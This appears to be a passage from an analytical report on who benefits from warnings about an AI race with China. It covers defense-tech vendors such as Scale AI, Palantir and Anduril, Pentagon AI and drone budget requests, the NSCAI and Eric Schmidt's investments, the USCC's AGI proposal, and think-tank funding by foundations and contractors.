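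A candidate who won after ads about Trump cannot claim a mandate from voters to exempt AI companies from state laws. The omission of the race argument from the ads also suggests that the donors' consultants expected it to win fewer votes than party loyalty, though they may still have thought it would help a little.

### Whether the China appeal persuades voters

Polls offer little evidence that warnings about China have won support for data centers. A Heatmap poll in August 2025, which Masley cites, found registered voters evenly split on having a data center nearby. By May 2026, after months of such warnings from industry groups, 71% were opposed and 21% in favor. The warnings may have slowed the change or had no effect. We can't tell which from the two polls, because electricity prices and construction plans were also in the news.

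Gallup came closer to testing the trade-off in 2025. It found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. But the question didn't mention China, and some of the 80% might have answered differently if it had.

Accusing opponents of working for China may be a worse tactic than warning about Chinese competition. Researchers told Fortune (2026) that such rhetoric hurts the effort to build data centers more than it helps. This is their judgment, not an experimental result, but it fits what happened in Utah, where the investor Kevin O'Leary wanted to build a data center about twice the size of Manhattan. In May 2026 he accused two local organizations of acting for the Chinese government and said it was "an irrefutable fact" that China was stirring up opposition to data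 centers. He later admitted that he had no evidence against the organizers, according to Richards, and now faces a defamation lawsuit. One of the organizations used the accusation in a fundraising video. After the president of the state senate raised concerns about the project, O'Leary agreed to shrink it to a quarter of the planned size.

A proper test would be to show two random groups of voters the same case for a local data center, adding a warning about China for one group. Any difference in support would show the effect of the warning. Campaign consultants routinely run experiments like this, but their clients have little reason to publish the results.

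## Defense-technology firms and Pentagon budgets

Warnings about China are an established part of how the Pentagon decides what to buy. The 2022 National Defense Strategy called China the "pacing challenge", meaning the rival against which the US military should measure itself. In August 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Officials planned to spend about $1 billion over two budget years. They decided what kinds of drones they needed and bought from companies whose products met those needs, including the start-up Anduril.

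### How vendors influence what the Pentagon buys

Most large purchases move from strategy to requirement to budget to contract. The Department of Defense's *FY 2026 Program Acquisition Costs by Weapon System* (2025) presents $384.3 billion in requested spending on weapons and research as carrying out the administration's interim defense strategy. A company that helps describe the threat or shape the requirement can therefore influence a purchase long before anyone bids for the contract.

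Executives testify to Congress about the threat, and some serve on official advisory bodies. Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt chaired the 2021 national security commission, which called for a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending. Two years later he founded White Stork, which develops attack drones for Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Governments also hire from vendors. According to Transformer, Michael Kratsios, the addressee of OpenAI's letter about the electron gap, is a former managing director at Scale AI, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, advises the CEO of the software company Palantir.

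When officials test vendors' products, the vendors have a chance to steer requirements toward what they already sell. Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, said that staff of the office that succeeded Replicator are "with these companies live, right now", trying out systems and giving feedback (DefenseScoop, *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons*, 2026). Officials need this contact, because otherwise they might ask for something that nobody can build.

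### Scale AI from testimony to takeover

Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI in 2016 to prepare data for training AI models. In 2022, the company made a deal with the Pentagon that let agencies place orders worth up to $249 million. Transformer cites this deal as an example of a lucrative contract.

In July 2023 Wang told a House Armed Services subcommittee that America risked ceding global influence and democracy to adversaries like China if it did not win on AI. *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024), the hearing transcript, records his five-part plan: more money for AI, better use of military data, testing of AI models, new AI projects for warfighting and more training for staff. It also records Scale's own work in these areas. The company labeled data for the military, had a role in building a platform to evaluate language models, and had set up an AI center in St. Louis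 with more than 300 jobs. Wang was open about these interests, and he may also have sincerely believed that data was what the military lacked.

The letter behind his "AI War" advertisement of January 2025, which Scale AI published on its website, made five requests of the new president.

| Request | What Scale could gain |
|---|---|
| Spend more on AI, and more of it on data and compute | More customers for its data services |
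| Review regulations that affect the AI workforce | Possibly lighter rules for its own workforce |
| Make all federal agencies "AI-ready" by 2027 | Work organizing the agencies' data |
| Produce the world's cheapest energy | Little directly, though its customers run data centers |
| Regulate AI by sector and develop federal standards for testing models | Demand for its testing services |

Wang wrote in his letter that leading technology companies put about 60% of their AI investment into compute, 30% into data and 10% into algorithms, while the government put roughly 90% into algorithms. He cited no source for either split. If he was right, a $1.8 billion government program would spend at most about $180 million on data, and adopting the industry's split would raise that to $540 million. In *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025), Wang said he made his recommendations because the new White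 House planned to support technology aggressively and wanted the industry's advice.

Six weeks after the ad, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose Scale to lead Thunderforge, a project that uses AI agents in military planning. Such awards usually take longer than six weeks to arrange, so the ad probably didn't lead to this one. Scale also lost a customer that year. Wang had told Congress in 2023 that Scale was developing data tools for the Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the 2026 budget request confirmed the Army was canceling the vehicle.

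In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired Wang to lead its work on superintelligence. That is 57 times the ceiling of the 2022 Pentagon agreement. Fortune (2025) attributes Wang's wealth to Scale's worldwide network of data-labeling contractors. Meta wanted Wang and his company's expertise for its own AI models, so the payment is weak evidence of the value of his warnings about China. Those warnings were more useful for Scale's much smaller government business.

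### The claim that China spends three times as much

Wang told the subcommittee in 2023 that China was on track to spend "roughly three times the U.S. Government on AI" that year. His figure for China, $14.75 billion, came from *China's AI market spending to cover 10% of world total in 2023* (2023), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The figure was a forecast by the market research firm IDC for China's whole AI market, including spending by private companies. Wang was therefore comparing public and private spending in China with US government spending alone. His ratio implies a US figure of about $4.9 billion.

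IDC's forecasts allow a fairer comparison. CGTN reported that China would account for about 10% of world AI spending, and IDC (2023) expected the United States to account for more than 50%:

- World: $14.75 billion ÷ 0.10 ≈ $148 billion
- United States: more than half of $148 billion, or over $74 billion
- United States compared with China: more than 5 to 1

The comparison therefore favors the United States once both figures include private spending. IDC also gave China the slowest growth rate of the markets it compared.

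These figures don't show which government spends more, because Chinese state money also reaches AI through investment funds and local subsidies, which are hard to count. The evidence on military spending is better. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used procurement records from 2020 to estimate that China's military probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, which they called roughly equivalent to US military spending on AI.

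Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, gave a different figure at the same hearing. He said he understood that China was spending almost ten times as much on AI as the United States as a percentage of its military budget. If each military spent $1.6 billion in 2020, when China's official budget was about $180 billion and America's about $700 billion, China's percentage would be about four times America's. It could be higher, because CSET's estimate is a minimum. In his January 2025 letter, Wang wrote that China's government outspent America's "by about 10 times on AI implementation and adoption". He was comparing total amounts rather than percentages, and he gave no source.

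Time made the 2023 error harder to spot by reporting that China was spending three times more than "the U.S.", leaving out the word "government". Transformer repeated the claim without correcting it, in an article critical of the race narrative. According to MIT Technology Review, a US Air Force general had used an even larger number in a 2018 speech, a projection that the Chinese government would spend $70 billion on AI by 2020. The projection's origin is unknown, and CSET's estimates were far lower.

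Wang's claim inflated the threat, whatever he intended. He may have misread his source, but the CGTN article clearly describes spending in China's AI industry, so anyone who checked the reference could have found the mistake.

### Palantir and Anduril

Palantir sells software that helps military and intelligence agencies combine and analyze their data. Its CEO, Alex Karp, has presented the choice as one between American ownership of AI and Chinese or Russian ownership, adding, "We have to dominate and set the rule of law." Transformer, which quotes him, reports that Palantir won up to $10 billion in contracts. That figure is the ceiling of a ten-year agreement the Army signed in 2025 to combine 75 contracts into one, and the Army doesn't have to spend the full amount. Reaching the ceiling would take an average of $1 billion a year, compared with Palantir's 2024 revenue of about $1.2 billion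 from the whole US government.

Anduril makes drones and other weapons, along with Lattice, the software that controls them. Palmer Luckey founded the company in 2017 with colleagues who included former Palantir employees. Robotics Press' *Pentagon's $54B Autonomous Warfare Bet* (2026) lists a ten-year, $20 billion contract for Lattice. That figure is probably a ceiling, and a company can earn much less than the ceiling. In 2021, for example, Microsoft won an Army contract worth up to about $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. Soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and the Army had spent only a small part of that sum when Anduril took over the program in 2025.

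### The Pentagon's requests by year

The Pentagon's budget requests for AI and autonomy have grown enormously, but the Pentagon has also changed what it counts as spending on them. Each fiscal year starts the previous October, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026.

| Fiscal year | Request | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $0.8 billion | AI |
| 2022 | $0.87 billion | AI |
| 2023 | No figure given | |
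| 2024 | $1.8 billion | AI research, development and testing |
| 2025 | $1.8 billion | AI |
| 2026 | $13.4 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems, including the vehicles themselves |
| 2027 | $53.6 billion | Drones, defenses against drones, logistics, training and control software |
| 2027 | $48.9 billion | AI, including $46 billion for computing infrastructure |

Transformer gives the 2021 figure, and Elkind (2023), in *Pentagon’s $1.8 billion AI request keeps US in ‘race to achieve superiority’*, gives those for 2022 to 2024. The 2026 request was the first to treat autonomy as its own category, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems*. It included $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, some of which people fly by remote control. Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26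 request*, reports how widely the money was spread. The increase from $1.8 billion to $13.4 billion therefore doesn't measure how fast spending on AI grew.

The 2027 figures come from the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) of the Department of War, the administration's new name for the Defense Department. The $53.6 billion includes $16.9 billion to buy unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against them, $13.5 billion for logistics and only $4.5 billion for the software and control systems that let machines work together.

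DefenseScoop reports a 2026 request of $3.1 billion for defenses against drones, which brings that year's total to $16.5 billion. Excluding logistics money reduces the $53.6 billion request to $40.1 billion, or 2.4 times the 2026 total. Including it, along with $21 billion that officials listed separately for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced drones, raises the request to $74.6 billion, or 4.5 times the 2026 total. The real growth was probably between these two figures.

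Nearly all the drone money was to go through one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose budget would have risen from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

Companies could not count on this money. The administration had asked for it through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. In June, Senate appropriators saw this approach as very risky, according to *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026). By August, none of the defense committees' bills had funded the $350 billion reconciliation request that included the $54.6 billion (McDougal, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth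 was still asking for $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*).

### How much of the growth is about China

Officials and commentators explained the earlier, smaller requests largely by pointing to China. An industry expert told Elkind that the $1.8 billion request for 2024 would help America keep pace with China in "the arms race of our generation". A senior official quoted in C-UAS Hub's *Pentagon’s FY2026 budget emphasizes unmanned systems and C-UAS investments* also listed "deterring Chinese aggression" among the 2026 priorities, after homeland security.

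By 2027 the case for drones rested mainly on wars already being fought. The Department of War's overview attributes the drone program to lessons from "recent conflicts", and its unclassified section on autonomy and AI never mentions China. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine's ability to use drones against other drones cheaply and in large numbers. Spending on the war with Iran then competed for the same money. Republicans worked on a smaller reconciliation bill with $60 billion for the Pentagon, but McDougal expected it to pay mainly for priorities from the Iran war request, particularly replacement munitions.

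Private investors also responded to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, which *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) calls a major factor in the renewed interest in military technology. By one estimate it cites, defense start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion in venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024.

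We can't divide the budget by adversary, because a drone bought in response to the war in Ukraine could also help defend Taiwan. Replicator began as an answer to China, and the Pentagon later cited other wars when it requested money for the program's successor. But the wars involving Ukraine and Iran would have given the Pentagon good reason to buy drones even if China had no AI industry. They are a much weaker explanation for the $46 billion requested for computing infrastructure, which the overview justifies by citing the inefficiency of buying chips piecemeal and the need for an "enduring strategic advantage". Rivalry with China is probably a bigger reason for that request, which would benefit chipmakers and data-center companies as well as weapons makers.

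### What agencies and older contractors gain

A serious threat gives officials a reason to create new organizations, with their own budgets and senior posts. Hegseth has announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further and permit a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, equal in rank to those that run military operations in whole regions.

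The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group would also gain flexibility, since its request is largely research and development money. Whitney told DefenseScoop that this kind of funding suits technology that changes within weeks, and that the group can use it to buy items as long as it doesn't buy a large lot of one thing. That flexibility would make it harder for Congress to know in advance what it was paying for.

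Older contractors may lose from a shift to drones. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that if budget reconciliation failed, the department would have to decide how many "exquisite" (advanced and expensive) weapons it was willing to give up for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

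Senate appropriators nevertheless put far more money into established missiles. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* provides $40.6 billion for multiyear purchases of nine munitions, all made by Lockheed Martin or RTX. That is about 21 times the $1.9 billion it provides for munitions from new entrants, such as low-cost cruise missiles.

In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee justified the bill by citing the combined threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the low stocks of munitions that the year's military operations had exposed. A contractor with a working production line benefits from any of these threats, whether or not China is winning an AI race.

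### González's criticism and the reply to it

In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley Are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), Roberto González, an anthropologist at San José State University, found that the five largest military contracts with major technology companies between 2018 and 2022 had combined ceilings of at least $53 billion. He argues that the influence of venture capitalists, who want rapid growth and high returns, may lead the Pentagon to buy AI systems that are ineffective or unsafe in real conditions.

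His $53 billion figure is a sum of contract ceilings, so it overstates what the companies received. His concern about untested products is stronger. Microsoft's headsets are a good example, although Microsoft is an established company that didn't need venture capital.

Defenders of the new firms reply that China's military modernization is real. In the 2020 procurement records, CSET's researchers found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, for uses such as intelligence analysis and autonomous vehicles. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies founded after 2010. The researchers warned that Chinese advances would create new vulnerabilities for American and allied forces in the region. CSET's *The AI race* (2026) cites a newer study of thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. This evidence refutes the idea that American vendors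 invented the threat. But AI accounted for only about 1.9% of the Chinese military's public contracts in the 2020 sample, which hardly supports Wang's description of AI as "China's Apollo Project".

The new firms may also cost the government less. Older contractors often develop weapons under contracts that reimburse their costs, so taxpayers bear much of the risk of overruns. Anduril generally develops products with its investors' money before offering them for sale, so the investors lose money if nobody buys. But investors want a return, so a company that has already built a weapon has a strong reason to promote the threat the weapon is meant to counter.

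How much the Pentagon could save depends on what it needs to shoot down. The Army requested $6.1 billion for fiscal 2027 to buy 1,429 Patriot interceptors, or about $4.3 million each. If a new company sold a $100,000 interceptor that could stop a simple attack drone, the Army could buy 43 of them for the price of one Patriot. It would still need Patriots against ballistic missiles, which a cheap interceptor is unlikely to stop.

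## Who funds the commissions and think tanks

Many of the commissions and think tanks that advise Congress depend on donors with a stake in AI policy, and some have members with such a stake. These interests are less obvious than those of a defense executive who testifies about China, because Congress knows which company he runs.

A funder can influence policy in four ways, and each leaves different evidence.

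| What the funder does | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Chooses whom to fund | The researchers held the same views before the money came, and similar researchers with other views got none |
| Chooses the question | A grant or charter commits the organization to one topic, and it neglects closely related ones |
| Shapes the answer | Drafts change after a donor comments, or conclusions shift when a donor arrives or leaves |
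| Places people in government | Officials whom the funder paid or trained make a decision that other likely appointees would not have made |

Critics often allege that donors shape researchers' conclusions, which is the hardest kind of influence to show. But a donor who fears China can get much the same result honestly by paying ten researchers who already share that fear. Without any of them changing their mind, Congress gets ten more alarming reports.

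### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) in its defense act for fiscal 2019 and paid for it with public money. *The Final Report* gives NSCAI's mandate as recommending ways to "advance the development of artificial intelligence, machine learning, and associated technologies" for national security. Because Congress had asked how to advance AI, the commission was unlikely to conclude that the government should buy less of it.

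Committee leaders from both parties nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners and cabinet secretaries nominated the other three, according to NSCAI.

| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft), Andy Jassy (Amazon Web Services), Andrew Moore (Google) |
| Investment and philanthropy | Eric Schmidt (Schmidt Futures), Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners), Chris Darby (In-Q-Tel, a fund with CIA backing) |
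| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Ken Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Georgetown University) |
| Former officials | Robert Work and Katharina McFarland (Pentagon), Mignon Clyburn (Federal Communications Commission) |

The four technology companies sold cloud computing to the government, and the commission recommended closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI providers. In December 2022 the Pentagon picked the same four companies to share a cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. The commission probably didn't cause this, since the companies were obvious candidates and the Pentagon had been trying to buy such a service for years. But their executives were advising the government on how much to buy from companies like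 their own, and no commissioner came from a civil liberties group or a labor union.

### What Schmidt owned while he was chair

Schmidt ran Google until 2011 and stayed on the board of its parent company, Alphabet, until June 2019, after he had joined the commission. He also owned Alphabet shares worth billions of dollars. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chair. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* cites a count of at least 57 AI companies in the portfolios of his venture funds and other funds in which he has a stake. His spokesperson said he had complied with all disclosure requirements, but those disclosures went to the government, not the public.

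Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* adds that Schmidt's family foundation held shares in chip companies, including TSMC and Micron, each of which later won a federal grant of more than $6 billion. Shares in such large companies give an investor much less reason to want more government spending than a stake in a small start-up that depends on government contracts. If the foundation owned $10 million of shares in a company worth $500 billion, its share of a $6.6 billion grant would be $132,000, a trivial sum to a billionaire.

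America's Frontier Fund, a nonprofit investment fund, is a more serious case. An employee of Schmidt Futures incorporated it in September 2021, while the chip bill was before Congress, and Gilman Louie, Schmidt's fellow commissioner, became its president. Schmidt reportedly wanted the government to put $1 billion into the fund. Louie then urged senators to spend more on technology so that Russia or China could never cut the United States off. The fund told the Tech Transparency Project that it had not applied for or received money under the CHIPS Act, though New Mexico agreed to invest $100 million in a fund that America's Frontier Fund manages.

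In 2019, one of Schmidt's foundations put nearly $17 million into a fund that feeds Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese investment firm with many AI holdings, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China's AI Industry*. That September, an aide at Schmidt Futures asked commission staff to suggest people in AI whom Schmidt could meet in a personal capacity in China. The request may have broken ethics rules against using government employees for private purposes. But the investment is weak evidence of whether he believed his own warnings. It amounted to less than 0.2% of his fortune, and he could have seen Chinese AI companies as a threat because he expected them to do well.

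The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) offers a simpler explanation for his views, that Beijing's stated goals in AI, quantum computing and robotics impressed him. His investments don't rule this out, but Congress should have known about them when it read his advice.

### Which recommendations became policy

The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. VentureBeat quotes Schmidt's summary: "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership". NSCAI's *Appendices and Blueprints* shows that the commission supplied draft legislation and a funding table with the report, so a congressional aide could copy a proposal straight into a bill.

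| Recommendation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Make the Pentagon and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" by 2025 | In January 2025 Alexandr Wang was still asking for AI-ready agencies, by 2027 |
| Raise Pentagon AI research to $8 billion a year by 2025 | The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI that year |
| Raise civilian AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 | Congress provided a small fraction of this |
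| Subsidize chip factories, with a 40% tax credit | The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $52 billion and a 25% credit |
| Restrict exports of chipmaking equipment with allies | The US acted in October 2022, Japan and the Netherlands in 2023 |
| Give researchers access to a national computing resource | The National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 |

Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) reported the 2025 deadline when the commission approved the report. The commission did best on chips, where it had powerful allies, and worst on money for AI research. Schmidt said it had "played a big role" in getting the chip bill through the Senate, and the Tech Transparency Project largely agrees, but both had reason to exaggerate his influence. The $52 billion in chip subsidies came from a bill that Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner introduced in 2020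 and that chipmakers lobbied for. A worldwide chip shortage then helped persuade Congress to fund it. The Tech Transparency Project instead treats the money as part of the Endless Frontier Act, a separate research bill on which Schmidt advised Chuck Schumer.

There is better evidence that the commission influenced the text of legislation, even if Congress would have subsidized chip factories without it. Senator Michael Bennet said that his amendments to the Senate bill drew on the commission's recommendations.

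### The Special Competitive Studies Project

When the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt paid for its team to continue as the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) (Miller, 2021, *As National AI Panel Shuts Down, New Think Tank Emerges*). SCSP hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. Schmidt chairs SCSP, which operates as a program of one of his foundations. EPIC, a civil liberties group that sued for the commission's records, calls SCSP a privatized version of the commission.

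Schmidt and Henry Kissinger modeled SCSP on a Cold War project of the Rockefeller family. Bajraktari said they liked that model because of its "focus on a competitor". This is unusually direct evidence that a funder chose the question. An organization that starts by focusing on a competitor will tend to treat AI policy as a matter of who is ahead. Schmidt need not have dictated the answers, because he hired people who had already written a long report that he agreed with.

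SCSP also works with companies. In December 2026 it published *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, the final report of a task force on the future of work that it ran with Nvidia. The task force proposes policies to support workers and strengthen American competitiveness. Nvidia gains if employers adopt AI faster, whether to compete with China or to cut costs. Nvidia also wants to sell more chips to China, which makes it an unusual partner for an organization whose staff once recommended tighter export controls.

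### The call for a "Manhattan Project"

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000, has 12 members and reports every year. In November 2024 its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give AI equipment its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

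Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that he had proposed the idea. He had been Schumer's national security adviser and had planned the legislative strategy for the CHIPS Act. He argued that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if China got to AGI first (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

The USCC gave little evidence that China was trying to build AGI. Its full report runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only in recommending that the United States build it. On AI generally, the USCC found that the United States led in models, total compute and advanced chips, while China was advancing quickly. That supports the claim that the two countries are competing in AI, but it doesn't show that China had an AGI program for the United States to race against.

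Kuiken answered that Americans should always assume China is further ahead than it appears, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to find out. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said in May 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek gave him some support when it released a preview of R1 the day after the commission published its report, then surprised Washington with the full model two months later. But DeepSeek was a private company that published its methods, so it is a poor example of hidden progress. If officials always assume that China is hiding something, no finding about China could count against the program. Kuiken is defending the program as insurance, and to judge that argument Congress would need an estimate of the program's cost and dangers.

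Jacob Helberg, then a commissioner and a senior adviser to Palantir's CEO, went further than the report. "China is racing towards AGI," he told Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024). Palantir already had large government contracts and might well have won work from such a program. Helberg had a clear conflict of interest, but it doesn't explain the recommendation, which Kuiken proposed. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

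Kuiken has industry ties of his own. His official USCC biography, *Michael Kuiken*, lists him in 2026 as an adviser to SCSP, a member of an Anthropic advisory council and a board member of the National Defense Industrial Association, which represents defense contractors. Anthropic set up the council in August 2025, nine months after the recommendation, so a seat on it can't have motivated his proposal. Companies may seek out people who already share his views.

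### Open Philanthropy and the 2022 chip controls

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, distributes money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start CSET, which might not exist without that grant. RAND is much larger and older, and does most of its work for the US government. Politico reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year, which was less than 5% of RAND's revenue. The money could still matter a great deal to the few RAND teams that work on AI.

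According to a WIRED report cited by Transformer, several people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office did the key work on the October 2022 chip controls. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, sat on Schmidt's commission and founded CSET. He joined the White House in 2021 and left to run RAND in July 2022. Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan also went from CSET to the White House. Chhabra later joined Anthropic.

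CSET researchers Saif Khan and Carrick Flynn had already recommended restricting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2020, and Khan later worked on technology at the National Security Council. Open Philanthropy therefore helped build a group of experts from which the Biden administration hired. This is good evidence that its funding helped place people in government, although the administration made the appointments and several of the experts had established careers before CSET existed.

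Washington would probably have restricted more sales to China even with other officials in office. The first Trump administration had already persuaded the Dutch government to withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines from China, and had cut Huawei off from many foreign-made chips. Schmidt's commission had also recommended tighter controls. The CSET alumni are more likely to have influenced the design of the new restrictions. Earlier rules had mostly targeted particular companies, while the new ones limited the chips that anyone in China could use to train large AI models.

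Financial gain is an unconvincing motive for the original grant. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, which gains when its Chinese competitors lack chips, but Open Philanthropy funded CSET two years before Anthropic existed. The foundation also made a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and the foundation's co-founder and former CEO joined Anthropic's staff in 2025, according to Transformer. These ties give outsiders good reason to examine its later AI policy grants more closely.

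The foundation also funds the Horizon Fellowship, which pays for AI experts to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon began in 2022, so its fellows can't have had much influence on the October controls. They could have more influence on later policy, because a congressional office that can't afford an AI expert will rely heavily on one it gets for free. To show that influence, a researcher would have to compare the bills and votes of offices that hosted fellows with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one.

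### Donations from defense contractors

The Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors a less military foreign policy, runs a database of donations to the 50 leading American foreign-policy think tanks. When it launched the database in January 2025, it counted more than $34.7 million from large defense contractors over about five years. The Atlantic Council received $10.2 million, the Center for a New American Security $6.6 million and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) $4.1 million. Northrop Grumman was the largest corporate donor, with $5.6 million. The true total is higher, because more than a third of the think tanks name no donors.

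The $34.7 million averages about $139,000 a year for each of the 50 think tanks. Open Philanthropy's grant to start CSET was larger than all the contractor funding recorded in the database. Contractors also fund think tanks that study a wide range of regions and weapons, so only part of their money could have gone toward promoting claims about an AI race.

In an early case specific to AI, the consultancy and defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS produced a sponsored article in The Atlantic after China published its 2017 AI plan. They described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history", Transformer reports. A company that sells AI services to the military was helping to bring the issue to public attention, under a respected think tank's name as well as its own.

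Quincy also found in 2023 that when leading newspapers quoted think tanks on arms for Ukraine, 85% of the mentions went to think tanks with defense-industry funding. The finding doesn't show whether the donations changed what the think tanks' experts said, and most of the largest think tanks take some contractor money.

### Who funds the critics

Quincy started in 2019 with about $500,000 each from the foundations of George Soros and Charles Koch, who disagree about most things but both wanted fewer American wars. Its magazine, Responsible Statecraft, accuses technology companies and SCSP of promoting the idea that America should build AI first and worry about the consequences later. This criticism is roughly what one would expect given Quincy's donors, as are SCSP's warnings about China given Schmidt's backing. Quincy also competes for attention with the think tanks in its database. The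 database's figures are still useful because they come largely from the think tanks' own disclosures and anyone can check them.

Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker worked at Microsoft and Google when they founded the AI Now Institute. Its later funders have included the Ford and MacArthur foundations. AI Now wants stronger antitrust and privacy rules for technology companies, and Congress is more likely to pass such rules if it doesn't believe they would help China. Critics can therefore gain grants and influence from doubts about the race, even if they own no shares.

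The Tech Transparency Project, which did much of the research on Schmidt, grew out of a project that investigated Google. Oracle, a Google rival, confirmed in 2016 that it had helped fund that earlier project. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Oracle's money might explain why the researchers investigated Schmidt, but the tax filings and emails they found are real.

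Transformer is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that funders buy conclusions. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds the center where Yi-Ling Liu, who wrote Transformer's critique of the race narrative, is a resident journalist. Yet Liu names Coefficient Giving among those that shaped the Biden administration's thinking, and argues that the resulting policy rested on a mistaken picture of China.

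The funding may have had some effect. Liu directs most of her criticism at the technology industry, and one article can't show what Transformer might have chosen not to publish. But the foundation plainly didn't require its grantees to agree about China. They tend to share a belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and someone who believes this might want to keep chips from China or to negotiate with it. Coefficient's money probably has more effect on which dangers people study than on what they recommend doing about China.

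Experts at the same think tank also disagree. The Carnegie Endowment published *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), which argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian countries in compute. Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, told Transformer that the idea of a race to AGI gives American policymakers an increasingly unrealistic picture of China.

### What studies of donors have found

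The best quantitative evidence comes from outside AI. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), the economists Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and colleagues matched donations by corporate foundations with public comments on proposed federal rules. After a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments were also more similar to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were. Regulators who read both might think the nonprofit had reached the company's view independently.

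The timing suggests that the donations had an effect, since a nonprofit that had always agreed with the company could have commented before the money arrived. But a group that already agreed may have needed the donation to pay for staff to write a comment. The economists studied nonprofits of all kinds, and a think tank with many donors may be harder to influence.

*No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022), by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, examines think tank research on nuclear weapons policy. Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed analysts and grant managers, some of whom described censoring themselves to avoid upsetting donors. Interviews can uncover pressure that leaves no written trace, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is.

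A similar study of AI policy would be feasible because Coefficient publishes a list of its grants, and think tanks publish their reports with dates and authors. A researcher could check whether analysts' recommendations on China changed after their employer received a grant, and compare them with recommendations from analysts elsewhere in the same period. If the recommendations stayed the same but the number of reports grew, the foundation would have amplified a view the analysts already held.

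## What members of Congress and the parties gain

Members of Congress have an incentive to warn about China because warnings can bring them votes, allies for their bills, attention for their committees and money for their districts.

### Votes

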